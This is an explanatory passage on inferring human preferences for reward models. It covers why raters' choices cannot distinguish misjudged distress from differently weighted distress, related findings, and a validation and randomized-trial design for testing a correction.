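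### Why choices alone can't separate values from mistakes

Collecting more choices cannot remove the need to ask recipients, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They explain that behaviour with a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including every mistake they make. For any reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs that behaviour.

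Raters' choices alone don't show whether they underestimate distress or give it less weight. Suppose one rater thinks a point of distress should cancel a point of helpfulness, but predicts only 60% of the distress a reply will cause. Another predicts it perfectly, but thinks a point of distress should cancel only 0.6 points of helpfulness. Both will make the same choice between any two replies. The developer should correct the first rater's labels, but correcting the second's would overrule an opinion about what matters.

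Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Three simple explanations fit any behaviour: the person wants nothing and just acts this way, the person wants exactly what they do and is perfectly rational, or the person wants the opposite and always gets it wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann show that these are about as short as an explanation can be in any reasonable programming language. They argue, without a full proof, that a believable account of human error is longer, because it would have to specify details such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

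Other kinds of evidence can help. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet in poker. She may want Bob's money and believe she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he does. Her call is the same either way, but knowing how she reached the decision would distinguish the two cases. Asking raters how much distress they expected is likewise a way to find out how they reached their ratings, though it doesn't show whether their forecasts were right.

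Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't provide. Using a validation sample also requires such an assumption, that recipients' reported feelings are the right standard for this label. This seems reasonable for distress, and the developer can state it openly.

Shah and colleagues responded to this result by testing two assumptions in their grid simulations: that people are close to rational, and that the researchers already know what people want in some tasks. With some rewards known, their method learned how people err and then inferred the unknown rewards, earning 89.5% of the possible reward on average. Assuming near-rationality earned 86.4%, and treating every mistake as random noise earned 79.7%. The known rewards in this experiment are the closest match to a validation sample, but the researchers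 had 7,000 examples with known rewards and only 1,000 without, whereas a developer would have far fewer known cases than unknown ones.

Later work has found similar limits with other methods. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) derives general guarantees on the error in inferred preferences, but only under extra assumptions about the person. One possible assumption, used in the Bradley-Terry model, is that people choose better options more often. The paper notes that a person would have to estimate the value of each option perfectly to fit this assumption perfectly. A rater who mispredicts feelings doesn't meet this condition.

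*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't determine both the average reward of a reply and how much people differ about it. Both can be determined by adding two anchors, which are the probabilities that a single reply's value exceeds each of two set thresholds. To estimate these anchors for distress, a developer might ask recipients whether a reply upset them at all and whether it upset them badly.

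An experiment on people's choices might avoid the need to ask about their feelings, but watching the choices alone is not always enough. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. Suppose half of an option's results are good, but the user mistakes 40% of the bad ones for good. The user then experiences 70% of the results as good and acts exactly like an unbiased user whose option really is good 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell these two users apart better than chance, however long the observer watches.

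If the bias depends on the user's beliefs, the observer can do better by intervening. When an option fails many times in a row, an unbiased user abandons it, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. This test can fail if the bias is fixed. A calm rater's underestimate of panic seems closer to a fixed bias, because it doesn't depend on a favourable opinion of the chatbot. Asking recipients how they feel avoids the limit that Biechy and colleagues proved, which applies to an observer who sees only actions.

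The economists Kőszegi and Rabin, whom Dandekar and colleagues cite, are more optimistic. They wrote in 2008 that people's mistakes are systematic and that behaviour can reveal them. This is compatible with the impossibility result only if something besides behaviour indicates what the person was trying to achieve.

### Testing a correction

When developers test reward models on held-out labels from the same raters, an uncorrected model has an advantage over a corrected one. In the earlier example of replies A and B, accurate raters would choose the blunter reply 45% of the time, but a shared forecast error raises this to 55%. A reward model that has learned the error predicts 55% and has an average loss of 0.69 on the held-out labels. A perfectly corrected model predicts 45% and has a loss of 0.71, so a developer who keeps the model with the lower loss will keep the error.

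In an extreme case from the grid simulations, the method that predicted moves better inferred much worse rewards. When Shah and colleagues dropped the assumption that people are nearly rational, their method predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves in new grids, compared with 62% for a method that was given some of the rewards. But acting on the rewards the first method inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible total, compared with 86.9% for the other.

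Checks of raters' consistency don't help either, because a steady error passes them.

A better test compares the corrected forecasts with new reports from recipients. Before fitting the correction, the developer should set aside some of the validation sample, keeping all replies to the same prompt together so that near-copies don't end up on both sides. Different people should receive the replies in each part. The developer then fixes the correction using one part and applies it to the other without further changes. Suppose the line from earlier gives these results on three replies that it wasn't fitted to:

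| Reply | Forecast | Corrected forecast | Recipients' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Dismissive | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Contemptuous | 6.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 |

The correction improves two of the three forecasts, but the average size of the error rises from 0.37 to 0.63 because it fails badly on the contemptuous reply. A developer who counted only how many forecasts improved would approve it. The results should therefore show the size and direction of the error separately for mild and severe replies. (A real test needs many more replies, and even a perfect correction won't match recipients' averages exactly.)

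A correction that passes this test may still change the trained model in unwanted ways. Ferrara and colleagues tried an existing method for reducing raters' bias towards long answers. It removed 77–89% of the extra length that ordinary training had added, but it overcorrected, and the models came to favour the shorter answer. At the correction's published strength, the smaller model's answers became very short and used more formatting than without it. A model corrected for contempt could similarly start adding so much reassurance that its advice is hard to find.

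The last step is to train one model with the correction and one without, then randomly assign new people to talk to one of them. Participants should report their distress and how much the advice helped, both immediately and later. Separate reviewers should check whether the replies break any rules. If distress has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the test needs about 141 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. The test also covers outputs that the validation sample missed, because the replies come from the newly trained models.

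If the correction lowers the weight on distress, some increase in distress may be acceptable when the advice improves. The developer should decide how much before seeing the results, and should drop the correction if people are more upset and no better helped. The dataset should keep the original choices and forecasts beside the corrected values so that the developer can undo the correction.
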